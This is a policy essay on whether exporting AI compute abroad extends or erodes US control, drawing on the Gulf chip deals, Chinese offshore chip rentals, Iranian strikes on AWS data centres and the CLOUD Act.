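The idea of trading chips for good behaviour is older than the Trump administration's deals. In late 2024 Transformer, an AI policy news site, described an informal practice of "conditional compute sharing" with the Gulf states. Researcher Tim Fist told the site that this could grow into a kind of "chips-for-peace" regime for AI. The best evidence for the leverage argument still comes from the Gulf.

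The main example is G42, an Abu Dhabi AI company whose chairman is also the UAE's national security adviser. According to the Foundation for American Innovation, G42 used to hold stakes in Chinese companies such as ByteDance, the owner of TikTok. G42 held talks with BIS in 2023. Bloomberg Law's *G42 Made Secret Pact to Divest From China Before Microsoft Deal* (2024), citing people familiar with the talks, reported that G42 agreed to reduce its presence in China or face possible punishment. G42 then announced that it was cutting ties with its Chinese suppliers. "We cannot work with both sides," its chief executive, Peng Xiao, told the Financial Times.

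In April 2024 Microsoft invested $1.5 billion in G42. To finalise the deal, G42 let Microsoft officials watch as workers dismantled its Huawei equipment, according to L'Orient Today, a Lebanese newspaper that cites a report by the Center for Strategic and International Studies. Fortune (2024) reported that Tarun Chhabra, a White House adviser, called the investment a positive development because it had pushed Huawei out.

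This was a real concession, since a company close to its government gave up suppliers and investments in the world's second-largest economy. But the company faced a threat of punishment as well as the promise of chips, so the episode shows what American economic pressure in general can do, and it is hard to tell how much compute contributed. L'Orient Today also found that Abu Dhabi as a whole was struggling to distance itself from Chinese technology.

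Microsoft took on obligations as well. Its Intergovernmental Assurance Agreement with G42 is, despite the name, between the two companies, and the governments only advised. According to Microsoft, the agreement is binding and covers cybersecurity, physical security, export controls, data protection, responsible AI and checks on customers. Microsoft also had to meet conditions in its export licences. Under Biden, these allowed it to build up the equivalent of 21,500 Nvidia A100s (an older chip used here as a unit of measurement) in the UAE. In September 2025 the Trump administration licensed the equivalent of 60,400 more. Microsoft calls the safeguards behind the later licences "stringent" but doesn't list them.

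The two Gulf governments' commitments are less specific. Under the May 2025 partnership, the UAE is to host a five-gigawatt AI campus and could import 500,000 advanced Nvidia chips a year. It promised to invest $1.4 trillion in the United States, and in January 2026 it joined Pax Silica, an American-led initiative to secure the supply chains for AI and chips. Egan reports that companies have agreed to more than $80 billion of cross-border AI investments involving Saudi Arabia. *U.S. AI Statecraft*, by CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, finds that the Emirati and Saudi partnerships vary a good deal in how much operational control the United States has and how clear the rules are.

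Chips came slowly at first. In November 2025 the Commerce Department let G42 and Humain, a Saudi state-run AI company, each buy the equivalent of up to 35,000 of Nvidia's GB300 chips. G42's maximum was 7% of the number of chips promised to the UAE each year. The US Commerce Department's *Statement on UAE and Saudi Chip Exports* made the approvals conditional on "rigorous security and reporting requirements", which it did not describe, and said BIS was still discussing them with the companies. It is therefore hard for outsiders to judge how strict the requirements are, and in January the Middle East Institute (2026), which favours building compute in the Gulf, urged Washington to publish them.

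The most ambitious condition is a monitoring system that G42 calls a Common Operating Picture. According to Middle East AI News' *G42 announces assurance framework project for Pax Silica*, it would verify where each American chip is and who controls it, and use cryptography to track what the chips are doing, down to individual tokens, the small pieces of data that AI models process. If it worked, it would come close to full supervision, because American officials could monitor a foreign operator's data centre continuously, without waiting for an audit.

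Accounts of the Common Operating Picture's progress conflict. In February 2026 Jacob Helberg, the State Department's under secretary for economic affairs, told a House committee that the system could give American policymakers "total transparency", but he also described it as a voluntary pilot, according to Combs (2026), *White House hails UAE company G42's 'model' work*. The American and UAE governments held a working group a month later. The State Department's release, reprinted by UAE Preferred, acknowledged that G42 was already operating a Regulated Technology Environment, a secure area with staff screening, access controls and continuous logging, but said only that G42 and its partners were "exploring" the Common Operating Picture. The UAE Embassy's *The UAE-US AI & Advanced Tech Partnership*, which includes events up to July 2026, calls the system a pilot in one line and in the next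 describes every workload as already tracked.

| Condition | Who accepted it | Status | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| Drop Chinese suppliers and remove Huawei hardware | G42 | Carried out at least in part | Fortune; L'Orient Today |
| Shared standards on security, export controls and customer checks | Microsoft and G42 | Binding on both companies since April 2024 | Microsoft |
| Technology safeguards in Microsoft's chip licences | Microsoft | In force, details not given | Microsoft |
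| "Rigorous security and reporting requirements" | G42 and Humain | Attached in November 2025, content unknown | US Commerce Department |
| Regulated Technology Environment | G42 | Operating by March 2026 | UAE Preferred |
| Common Operating Picture | G42 | Voluntary pilot | Combs; UAE Embassy |

The conditions that are clearly in force mostly keep Chinese suppliers out and protect the hardware. The condition that would show American officials what the chips are doing is voluntary and unfinished. Apart from a reference to responsible AI in the agreement between Microsoft and G42, few of the conditions concern the safety of the models.

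### The July 2026 rule

On 10 July 2026 BIS moved the UAE into Country Group A:5, whose members get easier access to controlled American goods. The rule is the Federal Register's *Enhanced Favorable Treatment for the United Arab Emirates* (2026). It did not abolish licences for AI chips going to the UAE, but it exempted a list of buyers from needing one:

- UAE government agencies, including the armed forces, but not state-owned corporations or government contractors
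- G42 and its subsidiary Core42
- Amazon, Apple, Google, Meta, Microsoft, OpenAI, Oracle and xAI, with their subsidiaries

The exemption applies only if the recipient and every end user are on the list. General bans on dangerous uses and users still apply. Another company can ask to be added to the list, and the Commerce Secretary has 30 days to decide.

To keep their status after their exemption expires on 6 April 2027, G42 and Core42 must by then have become American companies or gone through the approval process. The rule does not define what would make them American. Five days after BIS issued the rule, the UAE newspaper Al Bayan's *«وول ستريت جورنال»: «جي 42» تبحث بيع أسهم إلى مستثمرين أمريكيين* (2026), summarizing a Wall Street Journal report, said that G42 was considering selling shares to American investors.

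Supporters of the view that exports extend control can point to that deadline. If G42 became American, the United States would have legal authority over an operator on Emirati soil, which it lacks when a foreign company runs the facility. Becoming American would also be a far larger concession than scrapping some Huawei hardware. However, a sale of shares may fall well short of making G42 American, and a company can move its legal home without changing who runs it.

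In return, BIS gave up individual licences, which let it attach security and reporting requirements to each shipment. The July rule names no replacement requirements for chips going to approved companies, sets no limit on their number, and doesn't discuss tenants who use the chips remotely. The terms on chips that G42 bought earlier presumably still hold, and BIS keeps an export control officer in the UAE and can take a company off the list. But it dropped the individual licence while the monitoring system was still a pilot, which is odd if supervision was the aim.

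The UAE may also have had leverage over the United States. The rule praises the UAE's part in Operation Epic Fury, the American and Israeli strikes on Iran that began in February 2026, and its investments of over $1 trillion in the United States. Freifeld (2026), in *US makes it easier to export Nvidia AI chips*, reported the change as a boost to relations with an ally increasingly important to Washington's Iran strategy. In Yu's reading, the two governments negotiated technology and capital together, with each commitment depending on the other. The Emirati investment fund MGX, for example, is a partner in Stargate, OpenAI's plan for $500 billion of data centres in the United States, according to CSIS's *The United Arab Emirates’ AI Ambitions*. In March the State Department had already called its promise of continued chip access "ironclad", although it added that the UAE must show "demonstrable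 security compliance". Having made that promise, Washington will find it awkward to threaten a cut-off.

Critics in Congress suspect that the UAE's gains on chips were tied to a deal involving a company linked to the Trump family. BIS announced in the same rule that it would look favourably on chip licences involving MGX. That fund had paid for a $2 billion investment in the cryptocurrency exchange Binance with USD1, a digital currency that the company issues. *Trump admin export rule benefits UAE firm MGX* (2026), a ChinaTechNews repost of a CNBC story, reports that Senator Elizabeth Warren attacked the decision and demanded that the Commerce Secretary testify. A report by the minority staff of the Senate Banking Committee had already listed earlier gains for the UAE, including the end of the Diffusion framework, alongside the Binance deal. The timing does not prove a trade, but the case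 shows how much the leverage argument depends on an administration that wants to use its leverage for public ends, because the officials who can impose a condition can also waive it.

### Linking compute to the dollar

Two proposals from CSIS, both modeled on the petrodollar, would add a financial condition to chip exports. In the 1970s Saudi Arabia sold its oil largely for dollars and put much of the surplus into American banks and government bonds, which kept up demand for the currency.

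Navin Girishankar, in CSIS's *Turning the AI Revolution into Dollar Dominance*, criticises the Gulf agreements for not addressing currency. He gives an illustrative example in which a country spends $10 billion on a data centre with American chips, then earns $50–100 billion a year by selling AI services abroad. Because the sales could be so much larger than the initial spending, he cares more about them than about the chips. He wants the Commerce Department to license advanced chips only to countries that commit to settling their AI exports in dollars or dollar stablecoins, which are digital tokens backed by dollars or short-term US government debt. He argues that stablecoins would leave a record that officials could check.

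Benjamin Jensen proposes a "tokendollar" in CSIS's *From the Petrodollar to the Tokendollar*. Companies would price AI tokens in dollars, trade contracts for them on American futures markets and settle in a dollar stablecoin. To support this, the United States would help finance data centres and power plants abroad, and might offer allies extra AI capacity in an emergency. Jensen wants the White House's National Security Council and National Economic Council to chair the project and the State Department to lead the work. He expects it to take two years of concerted effort.

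Either plan would use compute to strengthen the dollar but would do much less for control over compute. A payment record shows who paid whom and how much, but not what the model did or whether anyone tested it first. If payments for AI services passed through institutions under American authority, Washington could in principle block some of them, which would be a new kind of denial.

Enforcement looks difficult. In Girishankar's own example, a diagnostic model trained in Abu Dhabi might serve a hospital in Berlin through cloud systems on three continents, and somebody would have to establish that this counted as an export made with American chips. He calls a currency clause a simple extension of existing practice, citing recent trade agreements with Malaysia, Cambodia and others. But the terms he lists cover export controls, sanctions and investment screening, and none requires private companies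 to use a particular currency. Tokens are also a poor match for oil, because a token from a strong model can be worth far more than one from a weak model. Jensen recognises this and asks for measures that would "price verified AI work rather than raw output".

The eurodollar market needed no clause requiring dollars because depositors and borrowers found them useful. Companies that sell AI services may well choose dollars without being told to. If they would prefer another currency, such a clause gives them one more reason to look at Chinese chips. Girishankar wanted Commerce to issue guidance on currency within 60 days, but BIS included no dollar requirement when it rewrote the UAE's terms in July 2026.

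## The case that compute abroad erodes the supplying state's control

Days before President Trump flew to the Gulf in May 2025 to announce the AI partnerships, Phillips-Robins and Winter-Levy (2025), two fellows at the Carnegie Endowment, urged Washington to sell the region far fewer chips than it wanted. Their Foreign Policy article, *Don’t Offshore American AI to the Middle East*, compared unlimited exports to Russia's sale of Alaska for $7.2 million in 1867. Oil has since earned the state of Alaska more than $180 billion. They also warned that AI data centres in the Gulf could create a dependency as lasting as the one on Middle Eastern oil, which the United States had spent half a century trying to escape.

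Brookings' *The national security implications of building frontier AI data centers overseas* (2026) focuses on sites where companies develop the most advanced models. The paper is the first from a project with funding from Google's charitable arm. It identifies the risks as theft, foreign legal powers, dependence on the host, and physical attack. Phillips-Robins and Winter-Levy add that China could use American AI systems in the Gulf without owning them.

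Neither work opposes all hosting abroad. Brookings says that none of the four risks it describes necessarily makes a foreign site unacceptable. It aims to establish which kinds of computing can safely go to which countries, and on what terms.

### The host's hold on the site

A host government has authority over the people who work at a data center, as well as power over its building and electricity. It may also have the legal power to make the operator disclose data or change how the site runs. Brookings thinks this matters even among close allies, whose intelligence and data laws don't always suit the United States.

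Building a data center abroad strengthens the host government's position. Phillips-Robins and colleagues note that a government can require foreign cloud companies to take local partners, keep data in the country and pay tax. A company that has already sunk money into a data center there finds it harder to refuse these demands than one serving the country from abroad.

The same paper contains the best reply. A Microsoft data centre in Kenya is still largely a foreign operation, and Kenya does not automatically control the models hosted there. The site depends on foreign chips, and AI systems need frequent updates, so if the host state seized the data centre, it would still work but would fall further behind every month.

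That should deter a government that wants a lasting AI industry. It would do less to deter one that wanted something already in the building, such as a foreign company's data, or only wanted to stop work there during a dispute.

### What a thief could take

Brookings expects foreign intelligence services and insiders to be interested in a frontier data centre's chips, proprietary software, training data and model weights, and warns of theft, sabotage and hidden access. Nvidia's H100 and H200 chips are easier to steal than some other hardware because they are small enough to smuggle, while the Cerebras WSE-3, a processor the size of a dinner plate, is much harder to move.

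The theft of model weights would be the hardest loss to repair, because the United States can stop supplying chips to a thief but can't take back a copied file.

Phillips-Robins and Winter-Levy see a particular danger in the Gulf because of its ties to Beijing. China is the UAE's largest non-oil trading partner, and the two countries' air forces have held joint exercises in Xinjiang. When G42 broke with Huawei in 2023, China did not protest, although it usually does when a country rejects its technology. They call this silence revealing. Beijing may have thought it had lost little, but it could equally have valued the rest of the relationship too much to object.

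Neither they nor Brookings cites a case in which someone stole model weights from an overseas data centre. Hackers can also attack a site in Virginia over the network, so the added risk abroad comes mainly from local insiders and a government that can enter the building.

The risk depends partly on who operates the site. The Institute for Progress (IFP), a Washington think tank, recommends that the United States export cloud services run by American companies to countries that are not close allies, ideally instead of hardware. It considers these services more secure than sales of hardware alone. Keeping all training at home would also reduce the risk but not remove it, because a data centre abroad that only answers users' questions still needs a copy of the model's weights.

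### What the supplier comes to need

Brookings also expects dependence on host states to grow over time. Data centres are expensive and slow to replace, so if a large part of American AI moved abroad, host states could use that dependence as leverage in a diplomatic dispute. The United States might also have to defend the sites. Brookings cautiously compares this to American reliance on chips made in Taiwan.

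Companies would go abroad mostly for speed. Phillips-Robins and colleagues modelled a 100-megawatt data centre in ten countries and estimated that it would take about 22 months to start operating in the UAE and 24 in the United States. A year's delay costs an American site about $540 million, or 5.5% of its lifetime value, which is more than doubling the price of electricity would cost. American projects could also become slower, since a grid connection in Northern Virginia can take up to seven years and several states are considering limits on construction. If they took a year longer, the United States would fall to fifth place in the ranking, behind the UAE, Finland, Canada and India.

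Phillips-Robins and Winter-Levy thought there would be a race to the bottom even if Washington let only American companies build in the Gulf, because each would feel pressure to go there once its competitors had. Every company could be making a sensible decision while the US government lost bargaining power.

Phillips-Robins and colleagues compare the power a host could gain to membership of OPEC, the oil exporters' group. They think a host with even a single-digit percentage of the world's compute could do real damage if it could credibly take that compute offline. The comparison seems to overstate the host's position, because idle chips lose value quickly, unlike oil left in the ground, and the host would have to buy new ones from the country it had just threatened.

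The United States doesn't need Gulf energy very badly, either. The Gulf states together generated just over 800 terawatt-hours of electricity in 2023, while the United States generated 4,300. Phillips-Robins and Winter-Levy blamed the American shortage largely on slow permits and thought Australia, Canada, Finland and Norway could supply any remaining shortfall. Any dependence on foreign sites is still only predicted, since 78% of new AI compute went to the United States in the first half of 2026.

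Money may be a stronger source of leverage than energy. Brookings notes that several frontier AI developers rely on private capital, which has let Gulf state funds invest in AI infrastructure. G42's chairman, Sheikh Tahnoon bin Zayed Al Nahyan, controls funds worth $1.5 trillion. A Gulf fund can move its money much faster than a host can put a seized data centre to use.

Supporters of the Gulf deals reply, as Egan does, that China would supply whoever Washington refused. The Middle East Institute made the same argument about the UAE and Saudi Arabia in July 2025. Phillips-Robins and Winter-Levy had already answered that China could not make enough AI chips even for itself, so Washington could drive a hard bargain. They proposed these terms:

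- American companies could build some data centres with local partners, but not their largest and most advanced ones.
- Emirati companies would get only enough chips to train models a generation behind the best.
- The Gulf states would stop investing in Chinese AI and chips, pass export control laws of their own, and keep American and Chinese technology apart.
- American companies and officials would have enough access to check where the systems were and who was using them.

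The July 2026 rule gave the UAE a much better deal than this. It is the best evidence that a host can gain bargaining power, although the UAE's help in the war with Iran probably mattered as much as its data centres did.

### Renting what they may not buy

Export controls allowed Chinese companies to rent chips abroad that Nvidia could not sell them, and BIS did not announce a rule against this until 16 November 2026.

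Chinese companies rent advanced chips abroad on a large scale. Tan reports that INF Tech, a Shanghai start-up, used about 2,300 of Nvidia's Blackwell chips in an Indonesian data centre to train AI for finance and science. Alibaba and ByteDance trained their latest language models on Nvidia chips elsewhere in Southeast Asia. In December 2025 Tencent agreed to pay a Japanese cloud provider $1.2 billion for access to 15,000 Blackwell B200 chips. Chinese customers have signed five- to seven-year contracts for much of the compute that companies are now building in Southeast Asia. At least eleven state-linked Chinese entities have also sought restricted American technology through cloud services in third countries.

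Tan says these arrangements were legal. Critics of the trade see this as the problem, because the United States was refusing to sell China a chip while letting it have the chip's output.

One objection is that the individual deals are small. INF Tech's 2,300 chips are enough to adapt an existing frontier model, but Tan estimates that training a new one would take orders of magnitude more. The objection is weaker for Alibaba and ByteDance, which seem to have relied on rented chips for their most advanced models.

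American action against the rentals also drew Chinese retaliation. When the United States extended its export controls to the majority-owned subsidiaries of restricted Chinese companies in 2025, China restricted exports of rare earths, the metals used in magnets for weapons and many other products. China makes 93% of the world's magnets. Both governments then suspended their measures for a year. *US reviews China's remote access to Nvidia chips* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that the Commerce Department also drafted and then shelved a rule to curb chip sales to Malaysia and Thailand. American control over compute abroad is less useful if China can retaliate this strongly when the United States exercises it.

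### Kimi K3

In July 2026 Moonshot AI, a Beijing company, released Kimi K3, a model whose weights anyone can download. It scored nearly as well on benchmarks as the latest systems from Anthropic and OpenAI. *White House: Moonshot used banned Nvidia chips for Kimi K3* (Stan, 2026) reports that within days Kratsios, the US president's science adviser, wrote on X that Moonshot had obtained servers with GB300 chips and had also used GB300s in Thailand, "likely to train its AI models". The GB300 belongs to the Blackwell line, which American companies may not sell to Chinese firms.

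Kratsios treated both as breaches of the rules, but using chips in Thailand remotely was legal at the time. If Moonshot did acquire the servers, somebody probably broke American export controls. Ferreira (2026) reported in *China's Moonshot AI reportedly used Nvidia Blackwell chips for training Kimi K3* that the purchases also got around China's import controls. Stanciuc adds that Kratsios had not coordinated his post with the Commerce Department, which began a review of offshore rentals a few days later.

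Nobody outside Moonshot seems to know how much of K3's training took place on rented chips, and Kratsios said only "likely". He also accused Moonshot of distilling Anthropic's Fable model by training K3 on Fable's answers. If that is true, some of K3's quality came from a source that no chip control would have restricted.

In November, Hess (2026), in *Moonshot AI reportedly seeking access to Nvidia GPUs through European neoclouds*, described a legal search for capacity from European neoclouds, which are cloud companies that specialise in renting out AI chips. Four days later, Stan (2026), in *Documents show Moonshot AI renting Nvidia B300 servers in China*, reported a contract for 32 servers containing another banned Blackwell chip, this time inside China. Moonshot disputes the documents.

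Within a week of BIS announcing its rule, and before the rule took effect, Moonshot dropped a $150 million deal for Blackwell chips in an Indonesian data centre, according to The Information's *China's Moonshot AI Scraps $150 Million Deal to Access Nvidia Chips*. The United States evidently still had the power to stop Chinese companies from renting in Indonesia and had chosen not to use it. But that power applies only to future models, since no chip rule can recall K3, which is already on other people's computers.

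### Megaspeed

Megaspeed, a Singapore cloud company with subsidiaries in Malaysia, Thailand and Indonesia, is the best-documented case of an offshore operator serving a Chinese customer. Nvidia made it an official partner in November 2023, and it then bought billions of dollars' worth of Nvidia chips.

Much of the money behind Megaspeed was Chinese. *US blacklists Alibaba's Singapore unit Apex over its Megaspeed ties* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that Apex, an Alibaba subsidiary in Singapore, paid Megaspeed up to $474 million in advance in June 2024. Megaspeed began importing Nvidia chips within a week. AsiaOne's *What we know about Megaspeed, the Nvidia customer blacklisted by US* (2026) cites a source who told Reuters that Apex had paid Megaspeed and other companies about $4.2 billion in total to reserve compute in Southeast Asia. Such deposits are common because neoclouds like to have a customer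 before they buy chips.

Tencent's contract works out to $80,000 a chip. At that price, $4.2 billion would rent about 52,000 B200s. If each B200 does the work of two or three H100s, that is roughly 5–8% of the compute inside China, by Epoch AI's estimates. The true figure could easily be half or double that, because the contracts may differ in length and a deposit may cover only part of the rent. It would still be well below Epoch AI's median estimate for smuggled chips.

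The deal also went beyond renting chips. Megaspeed's Malaysian subsidiary, Speedmatrix, which ran the chips, pledged its entire business as security to Apex, an Alibaba company. A default would have given Apex a claim on that business, which had assets of 8.8 billion ringgit (about $2.2 billion) at the end of 2024.

American officials opened an investigation fairly early, in 2024. In February 2025 Singapore opened its own investigation into possible false declarations about servers. That June the two governments inspected Megaspeed's Singapore site together and interviewed its chief executive, Alice Huang. Nvidia then stopped selling to the company.

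Hosting compute abroad can erode the supplying state's control because the host state has physical and legal power over the data centre. The host can seize the hardware, compel the operator to give it access, or restrict the power supply. The supplying state can respond by withholding new chips, software updates and technical support, but these measures may not stop the host from using the chips it already has. The supplier's leverage also weakens if the host can buy adequate chips elsewhere. If the supplier's own companies come to depend on the foreign site, the host gains leverage in return, since it can threaten to disrupt their work.

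On 23 November the Commerce Department put Megaspeed, Apex and five related companies on the Entity List, its trade blacklist, citing a "significant risk" that they were or would become involved in diverting chips to users barred from having them. Nobody has found that Megaspeed broke the rules. It denies wrongdoing, and Alibaba says that Apex has never diverted restricted chips and that it will fight the listing.

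| Chinese company | What it reportedly used | Known size | Legal position | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| INF Tech | Blackwell chips in Indonesia | About 2,300 chips | Legal | Tan |
| Alibaba, ByteDance | Nvidia chips in Southeast Asia | Unknown | Legal | Tan |
| Tencent | B200s from a Japanese provider | 15,000 chips, $1.2 billion | Legal | Tan |
| Moonshot | GB300 servers that it acquired | Unknown | Allegedly illegal | Stan |
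| Moonshot | GB300s in Thailand, remotely | Unknown | Legal at the time, though the White House objected | Stan; Stanciuc |
| Moonshot | B300 servers in China | 32 servers | Unknown; Moonshot disputes the documents | Stan |
| Moonshot | Blackwell chips in Indonesia | $150 million | Legal when agreed, then dropped | The Information |
| Alibaba, through Apex | Compute from Megaspeed | Up to $474 million in advance | Renting was legal; diversion suspected, not proven | Stanciuc; AsiaOne |

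The investigation shows how hard supervision is when evidence is split among several governments. American officials needed Singapore's help to inspect the site, while Singapore complained that the FBI and the Justice Department had responded to its repeated requests with only "limited" help for its own inquiry into chip deals. The blacklisting came about two years after the American investigation began.

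The host states' response, however, counts against the idea that hosting gives them the upper hand. *Malaysia to warn data centres over US-blacklisted firms* (Tan Ai Leng, 2026) reported that, the day after the listing, Malaysia said it would advise every data centre in the country not to host, lease space to or serve the seven companies. Malaysia has 55 data centres in operation and has approved 117 projects, and most of that industry would struggle without American chips. Singapore's prime minister said his country did not want to be a conduit for avoiding American controls. *Singapore studying new US rules on AI chip exports* (Garekar, 2026) reported that the government was also asking Washington how Singaporean companies could keep "trusted access" to chips. Both governments behaved as though they needed the United States more than it needed them. The UAE is in a stronger position because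 of its oil money and its place in American strategy against Iran.

### Attacks on data centres in the Gulf

On 1 March 2026 Iranian drones struck two data centres in the UAE belonging to Amazon Web Services (AWS), Amazon's cloud business, and damaged a third in Bahrain. AWS confirmed structural damage, power failures, and water damage from the fire suppression systems. Iran's Revolutionary Guard claimed responsibility and said it had attacked Amazon for supporting the US military.

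Six months later AWS had still not repaired the sites. In September it announced that it could not restore data held only in one of its three UAE zones (groups of data centres with separate power), according to *AWS ‘Unable To Restore’ Data Centers Hit By Iran Strikes* (Haranas, 2026). The Bahrain region was effectively offline. *Iranian strikes on AWS facilities left customer data beyond recovery in Bahrain* (Markovic, 2026) reported permanent losses of customer data in both countries. AWS advised customers to move elsewhere and gave no recovery date, and the UAE began considering underground data centres, according to *AWS tells clients to abandon Middle East data centers* (Tom's Hardware).

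The American-owned sites that Iran bombed were general cloud sites, and the reported losses are of customers' data, not frontier models. But the attack shows a weakness in the argument that American operators keep compute abroad under American control, because the American ownership that gives Washington legal power over a site also gave Iran a reason to bomb it.

According to Brookings, reinforced buildings and air defences are costly and may not stop a sustained attack by cheap drones. The host cannot solve the problem by treaty either, because it cannot guarantee that nobody will attack a data centre it has promised to guard.

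Most AWS customers recovered by restoring backups or copying their data to other regions. A company can protect model weights the same way by keeping a copy in another country, although each extra copy could be stolen. It can't back up the chips, so Phillips-Robins and colleagues would spread compute across many allied countries and avoid relying heavily on the Gulf. This would limit the damage from any one attack but put American compute under the laws of more governments.

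## The case that control passes to cloud companies and host states

A company that runs a data centre can close a customer's account without asking its own government or the host government. Some writers conclude that compute abroad mainly strengthens cloud companies at the expense of governments. A related debate is whether host states gain real authority over AI or only house the data centres.

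*Digital Disintegration* (Weymouth, 2025) argues that a few firms control the inputs to advanced AI and set the terms of everyone else's access. Weymouth, who teaches at Georgetown University's business school, calls these firms "digital warlords" because governments can contain them or buy them off but never fully control them. Their power comes from owning what others have to build on. For example, Nvidia's programming interface, CUDA, has become the standard for AI development without any government's approval, and it makes Nvidia's position hard to challenge. The firms can also trade access to their systems for cheap energy or data centre investment.

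In Weymouth's account, governments push back with export controls, bans on foreign platforms, and alliances that give the firms a role in governing AI. This makes the theory hard to test, because a company that obeys a government could be its subordinate or its partner. Cases in which a company cut off a customer abroad are more useful, because researchers can sometimes find out who made the decision.

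Ereli (2026), in *The Compute Hierarchy*, written for the Abu Dhabi research centre TRENDS, argues that a country with suitable land and energy can turn hosting into bargaining power with the United States and China, which together dominate most of the industry. But Ereli adds that a host that gets its chips by siding with one of them gives up some freedom to develop AI its own way, and its future supplies depend on staying aligned. Ereli advises middle powers to stop trying to make everything themselves and aim to control a few layers, such as data centres that run models, models for local languages and laws, and chip packaging.

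### Who runs data centres outside the United States

The companies' power depends partly on how much of the world's compute they run. In 2024 Richardson and colleagues searched for data centre projects in 193 countries. They asked Perplexity, an AI search tool, the same question about each country, which was whether it had any "sovereign compute" projects, including partnerships with large companies. Where that gave no clear result, they used Google and trade databases. They took no information directly from the AI's summaries and reviewed every entry by hand.

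The dataset covers 775 existing or planned projects in 123 countries, with $360 billion of reported investment. A company counts as an operator if it runs the site or provides the cloud service, but not if it supplies only money or hardware. Chip counts are public for few projects, so investment stands in for compute.

| Operator | Share of projects | Share of investment | Share of AI projects | Share of AI investment |
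|---|---|---|---|---|
| American | 18% | 48% | 27% | 56% |
| Chinese (including sites in China) | 8% | 5% | 6% | 0% |
| Domestic, outside China | 10% | 11% | 16% | 19% |
| Other foreign | 12% | 0% | 1% | 0% |
| No known operator | 53% | 36% | 48% | 25% |

American companies run fewer than one in five of the projects, but those projects account for almost half of the investment, so they are larger on average. The largest uncertainty is that 36% of the investment has no known operator, partly because planned projects often haven't announced one. American companies run about 75% of the investment where the operator is known. If they also ran all of the rest, their share of the total would be 84%.

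Richardson and colleagues also estimate how much of the world's compute the US government could claim jurisdiction over. They start with the 54% of capacity that Synergy Research Group places in the United States and add 48% of the rest:

0.54 + (0.46 × 0.48) ≈ 0.76.

Using the AI figure of 56% gives a result of about 80%. Both numbers are rough. Synergy's figure seems to cover hyperscale data centres, the very large ones that the big cloud companies favour, and the 48% is based on funding for projects that may never be built. The search question may also have turned up more government deals with large American firms than ordinary commercial sites. The data end in the third quarter of 2024, before the Gulf agreements.

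Richardson and colleagues stress that this is a sample, not a census, and that information on China is especially limited. They add that Washington would probably have to negotiate with host governments before using its claims over American operators. The 48% figure also doesn't show who rents the machines or whether an operator has ever refused anyone, so it can't settle whether the companies or Washington has more control.

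Many governments have paid for local data centres in the name of digital sovereignty, but domestic companies are confirmed to run only 11% of the investment. Setbacks such as delays, cancellations or a lack of customers affected 12% of projects overall and 30% in Malaysia. But India, Taiwan, South Korea and South Africa have large projects with no identifiable American or Chinese operator. If local firms run those projects, these places have more authority over their compute than the 11% figure suggests.

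### The CLOUD Act

American courts can also obtain data through an American operator. In 2013 prosecutors obtained a warrant for a customer's emails that Microsoft stored in Dublin. Microsoft refused to hand them over and won on appeal in 2016 because the law did not cover data held abroad. In 2018, before the Supreme Court could decide the case, Congress passed the CLOUD Act, which requires American providers to produce data in their "possession, custody or control", even if they store it outside the United States.

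Capri (2026) notes in *The AI race isn't about models, it's about infrastructure* that the authorities may obtain users' prompts to an AI service, the model's responses, and records of who used the service, when and where. Capri sees this as enormous leverage over AI everywhere. That seems too strong, because investigators need a warrant or another legal order, normally for particular accounts, and the Act gives them no power to shut a service down. This power resembles the Treasury's subpoenas to SWIFT more than continuous supervision of a data centre.

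The Act can conflict with the EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR). Under Article 48, a foreign court's order to hand over personal data has force in the EU only if it rests on an international agreement, such as a legal assistance treaty. The GDPR allows some transfers on other grounds, so the two laws do not always conflict. When they do, a company that receives an American order for data in Frankfurt risks contempt of court if it refuses and a fine of up to 4% of its worldwide turnover if it complies.

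The CLOUD Act addresses conflicts between laws by letting governments make agreements with Washington. A provider can then ask an American court to cancel an order that would break the partner country's law. Britain has such an agreement, but the EU does not. *When Governments Pull the Plug* (Christakis, 2025) reports that the EU and the United States opened talks on electronic evidence in 2019 and made progress until October 2024, but the talks then stalled. Until they agree, a company caught between the two has to choose which law to risk breaking, which gives it a kind of power, though one that few companies would want.

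Christakis, a law professor in Grenoble, is mainly concerned with the power to cut customers off. Amazon, Microsoft and Google together hold more than 72% of Europe's cloud market, and since 2025 European politicians have worried that Washington could order them to stop serving Europe. The three most cited cases all involve Microsoft, but the pressure came from a different source each time.

### The International Criminal Court

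In 2024 the International Criminal Court (ICC) in The Hague issued arrest warrants for Israel's prime minister, Benjamin Netanyahu, and his former defence minister. President Trump responded in February 2025 with an executive order that allowed sanctions on ICC officials, and his administration sanctioned the chief prosecutor, Karim Khan. According to the Associated Press, court staff said that Microsoft had cancelled Khan's email address and that he had moved to Proton Mail, a Swiss service.

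Microsoft disputes part of this. Microsoft (2025) told Danish media that it had been talking to the court since February about the steps that led to the "disconnection of its sanctioned official", and that it had never stopped or suspended its services to the court. Its president, Brad Smith, made the same denial to journalists, according to heise online's *Microsoft denies mail blockade at the International Criminal Court*. But the denial was about services to the court as a whole, while the AP had reported that one man, Khan, lost his account. Microsoft did not say in its statement who had disconnected him.

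In the House of Commons Business and Trade Committee's *Oral evidence* (2026), Hugh Milward, a vice-president of Microsoft in Britain, later told MPs that ending the service was the ICC's decision and not Microsoft's. One MP replied that Khan would hardly have stopped using his own account, and that Microsoft had to follow the sanctions. "We did," Milward said, and added that the ICC could switch its own users on and off. Microsoft has since asked for the record to be changed, according to Briefly's *Microsoft asks UK Parliament to correct US sanction evidence*, so its clearest statement that the court made the decision is now weak evidence.

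Whether Microsoft or the court disabled Khan's account, the legal pressure came from US sanctions. As an American company, Microsoft risked penalties if it served him, and neither it nor the court had any other reason to cut him off. In this case Microsoft had little freedom to decide, and the Netherlands, which hosts the court, had even less.

The court then tried to reduce its exposure. ANP's *ICC bereidt zich voor op meer sancties VS, gestopt met Microsoft* (2026) reported that it had stopped using Microsoft's software in case of further sanctions. *Microsoft отказался от сотрудничества с МУС из-за ограничений США* (2026), in the Russian newspaper Vedomosti, instead reported that Microsoft ended the relationship because of the sanctions. ANP, the Dutch national news agency, seems the better source on a court in The Hague. CNews, a Russian technology site, reported in September 2026 that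 ProcoliX, a Dutch provider of cloud services and secure email, had dropped the ICC for fear of sanctions. If that is right, leaving American suppliers did not solve the problem, because a European provider with no American parent can be as cautious as the foreign banks that stopped serving sanctioned customers to protect their access to dollars.

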